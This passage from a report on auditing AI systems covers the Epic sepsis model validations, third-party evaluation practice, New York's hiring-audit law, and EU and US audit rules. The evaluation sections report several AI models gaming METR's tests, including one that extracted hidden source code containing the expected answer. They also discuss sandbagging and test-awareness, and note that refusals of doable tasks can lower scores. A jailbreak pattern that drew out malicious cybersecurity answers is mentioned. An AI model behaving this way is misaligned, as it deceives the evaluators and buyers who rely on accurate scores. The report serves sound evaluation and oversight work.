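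A team may also choose the tests it expects to pass. Suppose a flawed model has a 30% chance of passing a test on any one attempt. A team that runs the test five times and reports only the best result will report a pass 83% of the time. The auditor should therefore ask for a dated list of every test the team ran and compare it with the list in the report. A threshold set after the result is another bad sign.

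Lawyers may discourage written records, as Bogen noted. Minutes that list who attended a review but not what anyone found can be a sign of such advice. Avoiding records may be sensible for a single lawsuit, but it leaves the company unable to tell whether this year's fault is the same as last year's. At a minimum, the engineers need a written record of the fault, the fix and who approved the fix.

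Rushed reviews are the easiest to spot. If reviewers got a working version four days before launch and a typical fix takes two weeks, their findings could have changed the product only if someone was willing to delay the launch. A company also deserves some suspicion if it has never delayed a launch or if its reviewers never find anything. Manheim and colleagues say that outside auditors should treat an absence of internally reported failures as a warning. If 30% of hiring tools have a serious flaw and a reviewer catches 80% of those flaws, as in the earlier invented example, ten clean reviews in a row would happen only about 6% of the time.

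### The safety-washing charge

Manheim and colleagues argue that internal auditing easily turns into safety-washing, which means using the appearance of safety work to improve a company's reputation without making its products much safer. They compare it to a business that declines an outside audit of its accounts because it considers its own checks good enough, a refusal they call farcical. The comparison matters for frontier models because more than two-thirds of the evaluations cited in developers' system cards are internal.

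They also object that when a team finds a fault, it trains the model to stop misbehaving on that test, runs the test again and reports a pass. The public never learns that the company built an unsafe model, and other developers never learn what fixed it. The model may still have the ability, and anyone with a clever prompt or the means to retrain it could bring it out. They cite OpenAI's 2023 safety framework, under which a finding of high risk led to more safeguards until OpenAI could argue that the model was below the company's own threshold. They say an audit can't serve its full purpose if nobody can fail it.

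This objection is convincing when internal audits are used as public proof, but less so when the aim is to catch errors, because the whole point then is to find a fault, fix it and test again. Applicants are better off if the vendor's engineers repair the missing employment dates before launch, even if nobody outside hears about it. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision shows that a model can fail a developer's own tests and stay unreleased, although one such case is little evidence of how many doubtful models have passed.

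Google's accident supports one of the critics' claims, that training away the visible sign of a problem can leave the problem in place and make it harder to see. This matters even to a company with no interest in publicity, because a team that trains away every failure its tests detect may end up with tests that no longer detect anything. The team should keep some tests that nobody trains against.

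The main argument for internal audits is that outside reviewers depend on them. Raji and colleagues expected internal audits to produce documents that third parties could use in their own scrutiny. METR could not have reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face if OpenAI had not kept transcripts. Internal audits also depend on outside reviewers, since Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because METR was about to look at the records. Manheim and colleagues accept that internal audits have advantages and would ideally have both internal and external audits. They argue from reasoning and comparisons with industries such as aviation and accounting, and don't measure how often internal AI audits mislead people. People outside the companies also don't know how often such audits succeed, because companies choose which successes to announce.

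Companies could answer much of the criticism by disclosing the faults they fixed as well as the ones that remain. Manheim and colleagues want auditors to report safety failures even when the developer repairs them before release. The hiring vendor could give the employer's university team a full log of the faults its staff found, showing when each was found and fixed and which test confirmed the fix. The team could then rerun a few of those tests on the current version and ask about any fault that took 72 days to notice.

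## Informing the organizations that buy and deploy AI systems

An employer that buys the hiring tool can't rewrite its code, so a log of faults is less useful to the employer than to the vendor's engineers. The employer has to decide whether the tool works on its own applicants, whether it beats the alternatives (including its current recruiters), and which safeguards to add. It also needs to know when those conclusions will go out of date. Hospitals that buy diagnostic software and agencies that buy chatbots face the same decisions.

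A vendor's private review rarely settles a buyer's questions, because the buyer usually can't see it or compare it with a rival's. A public scandal about one tool doesn't show whether the next one is better. Buyers learn more when a credible tester uses the same method on competing products and they then try the product on their own cases. US hospitals learned how much that trial matters from a tool that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that needs quick treatment.

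### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to many US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In its documents, Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

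*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The study's counts, with the remaining cells calculated by subtraction, show what that AUC meant on the wards.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
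| Model raised no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Many of the 843 correct alerts were redundant, since only 183 were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time. That is one such patient for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic calculated its figures by counting a case as sepsis if the hospital had billed it as sepsis, and by dating the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore be credited with predicting sepsis that a doctor had already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies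 use, and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

Epic disputed the test. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company said the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. It also said they had used a low alert threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. But the threshold was within the range Epic suggested. Raising it would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases, and would not have changed the AUC, which covers every possible threshold.

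Later tests suggest that Michigan's poor result with the sepsis model was typical. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco et al., 2026) pooled the model's results from 11 sites and found an AUC of 0.65, with individual sites between 0.54 and 0.72. It also found that Epic's patient deterioration index scored 0.79 in outside tests, close to the 0.80 Epic reported, while its end-of-life model scored 0.76 against a reported 0.89. A buyer therefore can't correct for a vendor's optimism by subtracting the same amount from every reported score.

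### A better model that still varies by hospital

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and hospitals can adjust this one to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. They ran the old version in the background so that both models scored the same patients. The new version had higher AUCs at all four, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

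| Health system | AUC of version 2 | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The last column counts patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before they had a blood count. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the model's scores for these patients at that stage, so a hospital that relied on the model alone would have no warning for them. The middle column shows the risk of copying another hospital's threshold. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and perhaps far fewer.

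Some of the variation between hospitals comes from how common sepsis is in each. For example, a model might catch 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flag 10% of other patients. In a hospital where 70 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it flags 42 of them and 93 others, so 31% of its alerts are correct. Where only 20 in 1,000 develop sepsis, it flags 12 of them and 98 others, so only 11% are correct. The model's error rates are the same in both hospitals, but nurses in the second will learn to ignore its alerts sooner.

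The new model's alerts were live during the study, so they may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate than it is, though sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which makes this less likely. Every site had adjusted the model to its own patients, so the results don't apply to a hospital that skips this step. The researchers also didn't measure whether the model saved any lives.

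A hospital can do its own trial by running the model silently and comparing its scores with what happened to the patients. The hospital needs roughly 92 sepsis cases to estimate the share the model catches to within about 10 percentage points. That takes about 2,600 patient visits at Emory's sepsis rate and about 5,100 at MetroHealth's, so a small hospital may have to pool its results with others. The employer with the hiring tool has a harder problem because it never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job.

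### What a score is a score of

General-purpose models are harder to test because their performance depends on what surrounds them, including the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules that let them carry out a task. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) calls these surroundings the *harness*. The playbook sorts the claims that evaluators want to support into three kinds and recommends a different setup for each.

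| Claim | What a buyer wants to know | Setup the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model do this work at all? | The strongest realistic harness, tools and budget |
| Safeguard strength | Will the protections hold against someone who wants to get past them? | The strongest realistic attack by a defined kind of attacker with a stated budget |
| Comparison | Which of these models is better? | The same tasks, scoring and budget for all, in a shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance |

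The budget alone can change a result substantially. In a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI says evaluators should report such a result as a lower bound on what the model can do. But an agency with a small token budget and a basic harness will probably get less from the model than the testers did, so for that agency the published score is closer to an upper bound.

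The results of safeguard tests also depend on the setup. The institute's experts found one attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to answer all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. They then built a custom harness that kept the pattern in place over many turns. A tester who only typed in a few forbidden questions would have learned just that the model resists casual misuse. That assurance may be enough for a company whose staff are the only users, but not for one that puts a chatbot on a public website.

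Using the best harness for each model can be the wrong choice in a comparison, because a buyer couldn't tell whether the model or the harness produced the better result. The second sepsis study was a good comparison in that both versions scored the same patients, but it was weakened because only the new version had been adjusted locally.

### When the model games the test

OpenAI also asks evaluators to check for five problems that can make a score wrong. *Reward hacking* (earning credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task) and *contamination* (when the model has already seen the answers or can look them up) inflate a score. *Refusals* of tasks the model could do and *sandbagging* (underperforming on purpose) lower it. *Broken problems*, such as a task with a missing file or a faulty answer key, can raise or lower it.

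OpenAI uses METR's test of GPT-5.4 as its example of reward hacking. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had gamed the test in some of its successes. When METR stopped counting those, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

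METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organization looks for such cases. METR runs each task six times, for a total of about a thousand runs, and uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious ones. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to rescore them. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, so a buyer may have to choose a new model before good measurements exist.

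Careful testing does not always produce a usable number. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those runs were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. For a buyer, the cheating may matter more than the estimate, because a model that looks for a hidden answer key may also make unfinished work for a customer look finished.

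Sandbagging is harder to rule out. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to remove abilities or block its release, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those runs, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs of recognizing an alignment test. The correct answers are still evidence against sandbagging, but weaker than they would be without those signs.

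OpenAI is one of the companies these evaluators examine, so a buyer should ask whom its advice favors. Much of the advice is sound regardless of who gives it, and the GPT-5.4 correction halved the apparent ability of OpenAI's own product. Other parts are more convenient for OpenAI. It asks evaluators to include its coding tool, Codex, as a baseline when they test its models' capabilities, and it warns that too large an attack budget can exaggerate a danger. The playbook doesn't cover who picks the evaluator or who can block a report. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the teams changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that relied on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

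### Do buyers read any of this?

Developers of frontier models give buyers most of their evidence in system cards, which describe the model before release and usually rely on the developer's own test questions. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI also ran a test closer to real use. It took past conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, had the new model write the last reply, and counted the problems. The company cautioned that such results "reflect a particular point in time" because both the traffic and the testing methods change. An employer's staff may also make quite different requests from those of the average ChatGPT user.

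US health regulators ran something like an experiment on whether disclosure helps buyers. From January 2025, they required vendors of certified health record software to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it learned from and how its makers had validated it. Researchers at Duke University had already designed a one-page label for their own sepsis model, and DIHI's *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* recounts how the federal rules came to cite it.

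Within the label's first year, the federal health technology office proposed dropping it, saying that no public evidence showed it had improved care or led hospitals to test tools themselves, Healthcare Dive reported. The final rule dropping the label came on October 26, 2026, and takes effect around the end of the year.

The office had a fair point about the evidence, but a year is a short time to collect any. A label can't require a hospital to run a test, but it can make the test easier to design. An attentive reader of a label for the first Epic model could have learned that its makers identified sepsis from billing records, and so known to try a different definition. The accuracy figure alone would have been misleading because it came from Epic.

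*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) uses 2024 survey answers from 2,174 hospitals to estimate how often hospitals check predictive models themselves. Among those that used such models, 66% had tested most or all of them for accuracy on their own patients, 53% had tested for bias, and 53% kept monitoring after launch. A third did none of these for most of their models. The hospitals' own staff gave the answers, which don't show whether a bad result ever stopped a purchase.

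The need for such checks is growing. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI in 2025. Of those, 88% used at least one tool that neither they nor their records vendor had developed. The most common use was writing up consultations from recordings. A hospital can't test these notes with an AUC, so clinicians have to compare them with what patients and doctors said.

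### Certificates, insurers and the UK roadmap

Many buyers would rather see a certificate than run a trial. Vendors can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organization manages its AI, and UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, is developing a scheme to accredit the firms that certify them. Neither UKAS nor the certifier would have to check how well a vendor's product works, such as whether a hiring tool picks good employees. The certificate is still useful because a vendor with orderly records and a named person responsible for each system is more likely to notice a fault and tell its customers.

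Insurers could push vendors toward stronger evidence, since they lose money when an insured system fails. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that insurers are beginning to consider a company's assurance practices when they decide on coverage. However, techUK is a trade association with a stake in the growth of this market, and its article doesn't show how much the evidence changes a premium. Insurers also have little reason to object to harms that don't lead to claims, such as when a tool wrongly rejects applicants who never find out why and never sue.

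The British government set out to improve the work of outside AI assessors. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025 by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), counted 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market and valued the market at about £1 billion in 2024. Outside assessors made up a fairly small part of that market. According to ICAEW, the accountancy body, DSIT found that assessors struggled with uneven quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information and the pace of change in AI.

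The government considered several ways to guarantee quality and decided to work toward a profession, somewhat like accountancy. It promised a consortium to lay the groundwork and an £11 million fund for new testing methods. The consortium has since started, and BCS, the professional body for computing, describes its tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a study of what information assessors need. The study may help buyers soonest, because an employer could use its findings to list in a contract what the vendor must hand over. The code and the skills framework will take years to affect the quality of reports, and because the code is voluntary, it won't remove bad assessors from the market.

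### How good evidence misleads a buyer

The most common mistake is to treat a test of the model as a test of the product. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol partly in a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. That version is suitable for measuring dangerous abilities but not for predicting what a customer will experience. A product also includes the threshold someone set, the screen that displays the result and the person who acts on it. In the second sepsis study, the researchers calculated that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts nurses saw but wouldn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

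Averages can mislead in a similar way. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours. METR says that on tasks that take an expert about 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Despite its respectable average, it will be of no use to a buyer whose work resembles the tasks it always fails. METR's tasks are also mainly in software and tidier than most office work, and METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of a program scoring it.

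Test results for one version of a product may not apply to another version with the same name. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organizations still used its first sepsis model, while 95 used the second. An organization using the first may read that "the Epic sepsis model" now scores up to 0.92 and conclude that it has nothing to fix. Results also go out of date when the threshold, the mix of patients or the way staff respond to alerts changes. The buyer should list these changes in the contract and require the vendor to give notice before any update, with enough time to repeat the trial.

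A certificate is risky when it leads a buyer to stop evaluating the system. If the head of recruitment cancels the trial because the vendor has a certificate, the employer is worse off than it would have been without the certificate.

### Questions to ask of a report

A buyer with an assessment in hand can get most of what it needs from these questions.

1. What did the testers set out to show: that the system can do the work, that its safeguards hold, or that it beats a rival?
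2. Which version and settings did they test, and are they the ones we will use?
3. Did they test the whole product, including the people who will act on its output?
4. Whose cases did they use? A hospital with half as much sepsis should expect a larger share of false alarms.
5. How did they decide what counted as a correct answer, and would our own staff agree?
6. How many errors of each kind should we expect in 1,000 of our cases?
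7. How did the alternatives do on the same cases, including our current practice?
8. How did they look for cheating, refusals, leaked answers and broken tasks, and how far did the score move when they corrected for them?
9. Who chose and paid the testers, and who could have stopped the report?
10. What change would make the result invalid, and who has to tell us when it happens?

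## Verifying claims and legal compliance

An employer that doubts a report on a hiring tool can run the tool on its own applicants. A rejected applicant, an insurer that covers the vendor, and a city council that wants every such tool checked can't do that, so they need someone else to check whether a claim is true.

Suppose a vendor advertises that its tool never selects any group at less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. An audit of that claim needs criteria that the vendor can't change later, or the vendor may drop a group that did badly. The reviewer must be free of the vendor's control, since readers will discount a clean report from anyone who might have hidden a bad one. The reviewer also needs evidence that isn't public, such as the tool's decisions and the applicants' sex and race, because the vendor produced both the claim and the published figures. Finally, a vendor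 that fails must lose something, and it should lose more than it would by skipping the audit, a point New York City's lawmakers overlooked.

### How much an auditor takes on trust

Even a well-designed audit relies on some things the auditor hasn't checked. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers, so that readers could see what those things are. A higher level means that the auditor is more certain, not that the company is safer, since an auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

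| Level | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | Time and rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of one system through an interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents and key staff | Nearly everything the company says about its practices and its other systems | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Grey-box access to the main systems; samples of training and testing logs; decision records; staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Months; $1 million or more |
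| 3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; full records of computing use; any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Years; several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented an unknown way to evade the checks | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

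The wording of a conclusion should change with the level, even though a press release may call the work at any level "an independent audit." At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, she could say that she reran the company's own tests, got the same results and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. At level 3, she could say that the records of computing power rule out a large undisclosed training run.

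The higher levels also cover more of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors," in which an auditor is right about the part she examined but wrong about the company as a whole. A developer may guard its public chatbot well while its staff use a riskier research model. It may loosen the chatbot's filters a week after the audit, or store the model's weights carelessly. The attack on Hugging Face came mostly from an internal model, so even an accurate audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed the danger.

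Brundage and colleagues call level 1 the peak of current practice because most outside evaluators had less access. As of December 2025, the typical evaluator had the same access as any customer, and only a few got early or privileged access. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits, but acknowledge that work at this level wouldn't qualify as an audit by the standards of some other fields.

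Later work doesn't fit the scale neatly. METR's investigation at OpenAI drew on internal logs and staff interviews, which are typical of level 2. But the team was on site for days instead of months and, as at level 1, had to take some important facts on trust. An auditor who claims a level should therefore say which of its requirements the audit didn't meet.

Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet achievable, mainly because auditors can't establish that a company has shown them everything. To rule out a secret training run, they would have to account for the company's computing power using records the company can't forge. Level 4 also requires hardware that can prove what it is running, and laboratory tests that destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Much of this technology is immature. OpenMined's software for tests that protect both sides' secrets has so far run only on small systems that aren't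 in commercial use.

The obstacles are also organizational. A level 3 auditor can examine any decision, stays for years and takes no money from the company. Today's voluntary agreements fall well short of this. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. For now, they recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

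Many of the paper's authors work for organizations that conduct or promote audits, and they describe their cost figures as loose estimates. Sorting audits by what auditors take on trust is useful even to readers who doubt the paper's dates and cost figures. But it can't help if companies avoid the audit or the result has no consequences, and New York's hiring law has had both problems.

### New York's hiring audits

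New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor examine it every year, post a summary online and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but the law sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet. The law does not require anyone to check for discrimination by age or disability, or to find out whether the tool picks good employees. Cen and Alur point out that it also leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

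For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check how employers had responded. In late 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

The researchers couldn't tell whether this was mass disobedience, although it looks like it. They call the problem "null compliance." The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of its staff. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only the one whose recruiters rely on it more would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. Of the 26 that answered the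 researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One uses such tools elsewhere but avoids them for New York jobs.

An employer that does commission an audit has a reason to keep it private. A rejected applicant's lawyer can use a published ratio below 0.8 as evidence, whereas an employer that publishes nothing risks a fine only if the city discovers the violation. The fine is up to $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post them. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

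Selective publication may help explain why only 9 of the 386 ratios in their collection were below 0.8. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later gathered 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. The two results are closer than they look because the first is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits. Reports in the earlier collection averaged about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance (9 of 386) of falling below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one.

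Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.8, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 40 of 150 women, and the ratio is 0.53. If the tool selected all 50, the ratio is 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that assuming every unknown applicant belongs to one group is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

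Some audits included no real applicants. The law allows auditors to use test data when there are too few real records, and 16% of the audit reports did so. In at least one case, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so those scores can't show how the tool treats anyone. An employer can also use records pooled from a vendor's other customers, so the audit may include few or none of the employer's own decisions.

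The city rarely caught such problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had found one violation in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The city also depended on complaints, yet 75% of the comptroller's test calls about hiring tools never reached the department responsible. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

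The agency has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a bigger budget, more staff and early priorities that include algorithmic decisions. Stricter enforcement should get more audits published, but a low ratio still won't be a violation, because the law sets no minimum.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to a public archive and keep the old ones, because some employers and auditors had replaced last year's audit at the same web address. The city could also require large employers to declare in writing whether they use a covered tool, which would address null compliance because an employer that said nothing would be breaking the law.

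### Platform audits in Europe and a settlement with Meta

The European Union's Digital Services Act has some of what New York's law lacks. The largest online platforms and search engines must hire an outside auditor every year and give it access to their data and premises. The auditor can't have sold related services to the platform in the previous year, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or charge a fee that depends on the result. It reaches a conclusion on each legal duty, and a negative conclusion on any of them makes the overall opinion negative.

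The criteria are weaker. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, written before the first audits, warned that auditors would merely check that a platform had assessed its risks and that its remedies were "coherent with its own findings." A platform that overlooked a danger could pass without doing anything about it. Under the European Commission's later rules, auditors judge how diligently the platform looked for risks. That helps, but auditors still have to decide what diligence means for a risk such as harm to teenagers' mental health.

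Platforms published the first reports in late 2024. Auditors gave several platforms negative overall opinions, even though the platforms were paying them. A platform that receives a negative opinion has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. The opinion carries no automatic penalty, and the Commission has to build its own case to fine the platform.

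The Commission's first fine under the act shows how loosely audits and enforcement can be connected. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue checkmarks and for failures in its advertising archive and in researchers' access to data. The Commission had opened the case two years earlier and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports came out. The audits didn't prompt the case, though they may have given officials useful evidence later.

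A settlement between the US government and Meta left less room for dispute about compliance. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta over the software that selects which users see a housing ad, alleging that it discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics. Meta agreed to build a system that compares the people eligible to see an ad with those who saw it and adjusts delivery to reduce the difference.

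In January 2023 the two sides agreed on numerical targets. By the end of the year, the difference had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of the covered ads when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. The consulting firm Guidehouse would check compliance throughout the settlement.

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act | Meta settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A ratio with no minimum | Legal duties, some of them very broad | Numerical targets with dates |
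| Reviewer | The employer hires one | The platform hires one, within limits | Meta and the government agreed on one |
| Evidence | Real, pooled or test data | Internal data and premises | Meta's records, with a judge to settle disputes over disclosure |
| Consequence | A fine for not publishing, none for a low ratio | A written response, and possibly a separate investigation | A return to court |

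The settlement came closest to meeting all four conditions, but it was narrow. It covered whether Meta's software skewed the audience an advertiser chose, not whether that choice was fair. The government also had to sue first, and court oversight was due to end in June 2026. Courts can't supervise every employer in New York this way, but a legislature could copy the numerical target and give someone other than the company a say in choosing the reviewer. Upstart and its monitor reached a stalemate because they had no agreed number.

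### Where the frontier rules stand

Frontier developers face nothing as exact, though three US states passed laws on outside audits in 2026. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* summarizes the laws. Its publisher, the Transparency Coalition, is an advocacy group that advised on some of the bills, so it has reason to present them favorably.

Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which requires annual audits and sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results. Each developer must also write, publish and annually update a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If auditors mainly check whether a developer has followed its own framework, a company that writes an undemanding one will find the audit easier to pass.

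California began by regulating auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to set standards for independent verification organizations. AB 1405 creates a state register and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. The register could keep out incompetent firms, but depending on what the state counts as an audit, it could also keep out university teams. Under Virginia's HB 797, a commission only studies licensing and recommends legislation, which lawmakers could take up in early 2027.

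In the European Union, frontier developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to using independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. Under the second exception, a developer that doesn't want outside evaluation benefits from a shortage of evaluators. In Brundage and colleagues' comparison, the code fully covers misuse, unintended behavior and security. It only partly covers harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, which the California and New York frontier safety laws don't cover.

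The most immediate commitments follow a September 2026 accord between the US government and six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the deadlines the companies have since agreed to. By December 31, 2026, each will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

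The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because a company may hire its auditor a month before settling the standards the auditor might use, which the company will presumably write itself. A company that wants outsiders to believe the result could fix much of this with a contract that names the criteria, the assurance level, a completion date and the auditor's right to publish. A level 1 audit that began in January could finish by spring, while a level 2 audit would probably take longer.

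### Who has to prove what

Some campaigners against superintelligence think evaluations help the developers. They argue that an evaluation can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. They say a system built on evaluations therefore lets companies carry on until an outsider proves a model dangerous, when the companies should have to prove it safe. They add that evaluations achieve little without laws that force companies to act on the results, and that evaluation work draws money and talented people away from the campaign for such laws.

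Tests cannot prove that an AI system is safe. The UK AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to declare any system safe. The law determines who gets the benefit of any doubt that remains after testing.

As a hypothetical example, suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and an evaluation catches 70% of the dangerous ones and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes still has about a 3% chance of being dangerous. A company could release it under a law that allows any model that hasn't failed, but not, on the same evidence, under a law that requires the chance of danger to be below 1%. To meet that limit, the model would have to pass a second evaluation that is equally good and whose misses are unrelated to the first's, which would bring the chance just below 1%.

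Medicine changed its default in this way. Brundage and colleagues recount that the United States began requiring approval before drugs could be sold only after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and that the thalidomide disaster later led to a requirement to show that drugs work. A similar rule for AI would need tests for companies to pass. Anyone who thinks no test could ever be good enough should argue directly for a ban, as some of the critics do.

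Defenders of evaluations also say that legislators are more willing to require tests that already exist. The new state laws show that the growth of evaluations hasn't prevented legislation, but they don't show that it helped. Evaluations have also done some good without legal force. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by the British and American government institutes found problems that developers then fixed. This is a good reason to keep testing, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about the burden of proof, because the companies could have released the models anyway.

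The objection is therefore strongest where a pass serves as permission and a failure has no legal effect. Auditors can shift some of the burden to the company by asking it for a safety case, a written argument with evidence that its system is safe enough, and looking for flaws in it. Level 2 auditors check most or all of such a case. But the company carries the burden only if someone can stop the release when its argument fails. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it acted on its own tests and standards.

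### Audit-washing

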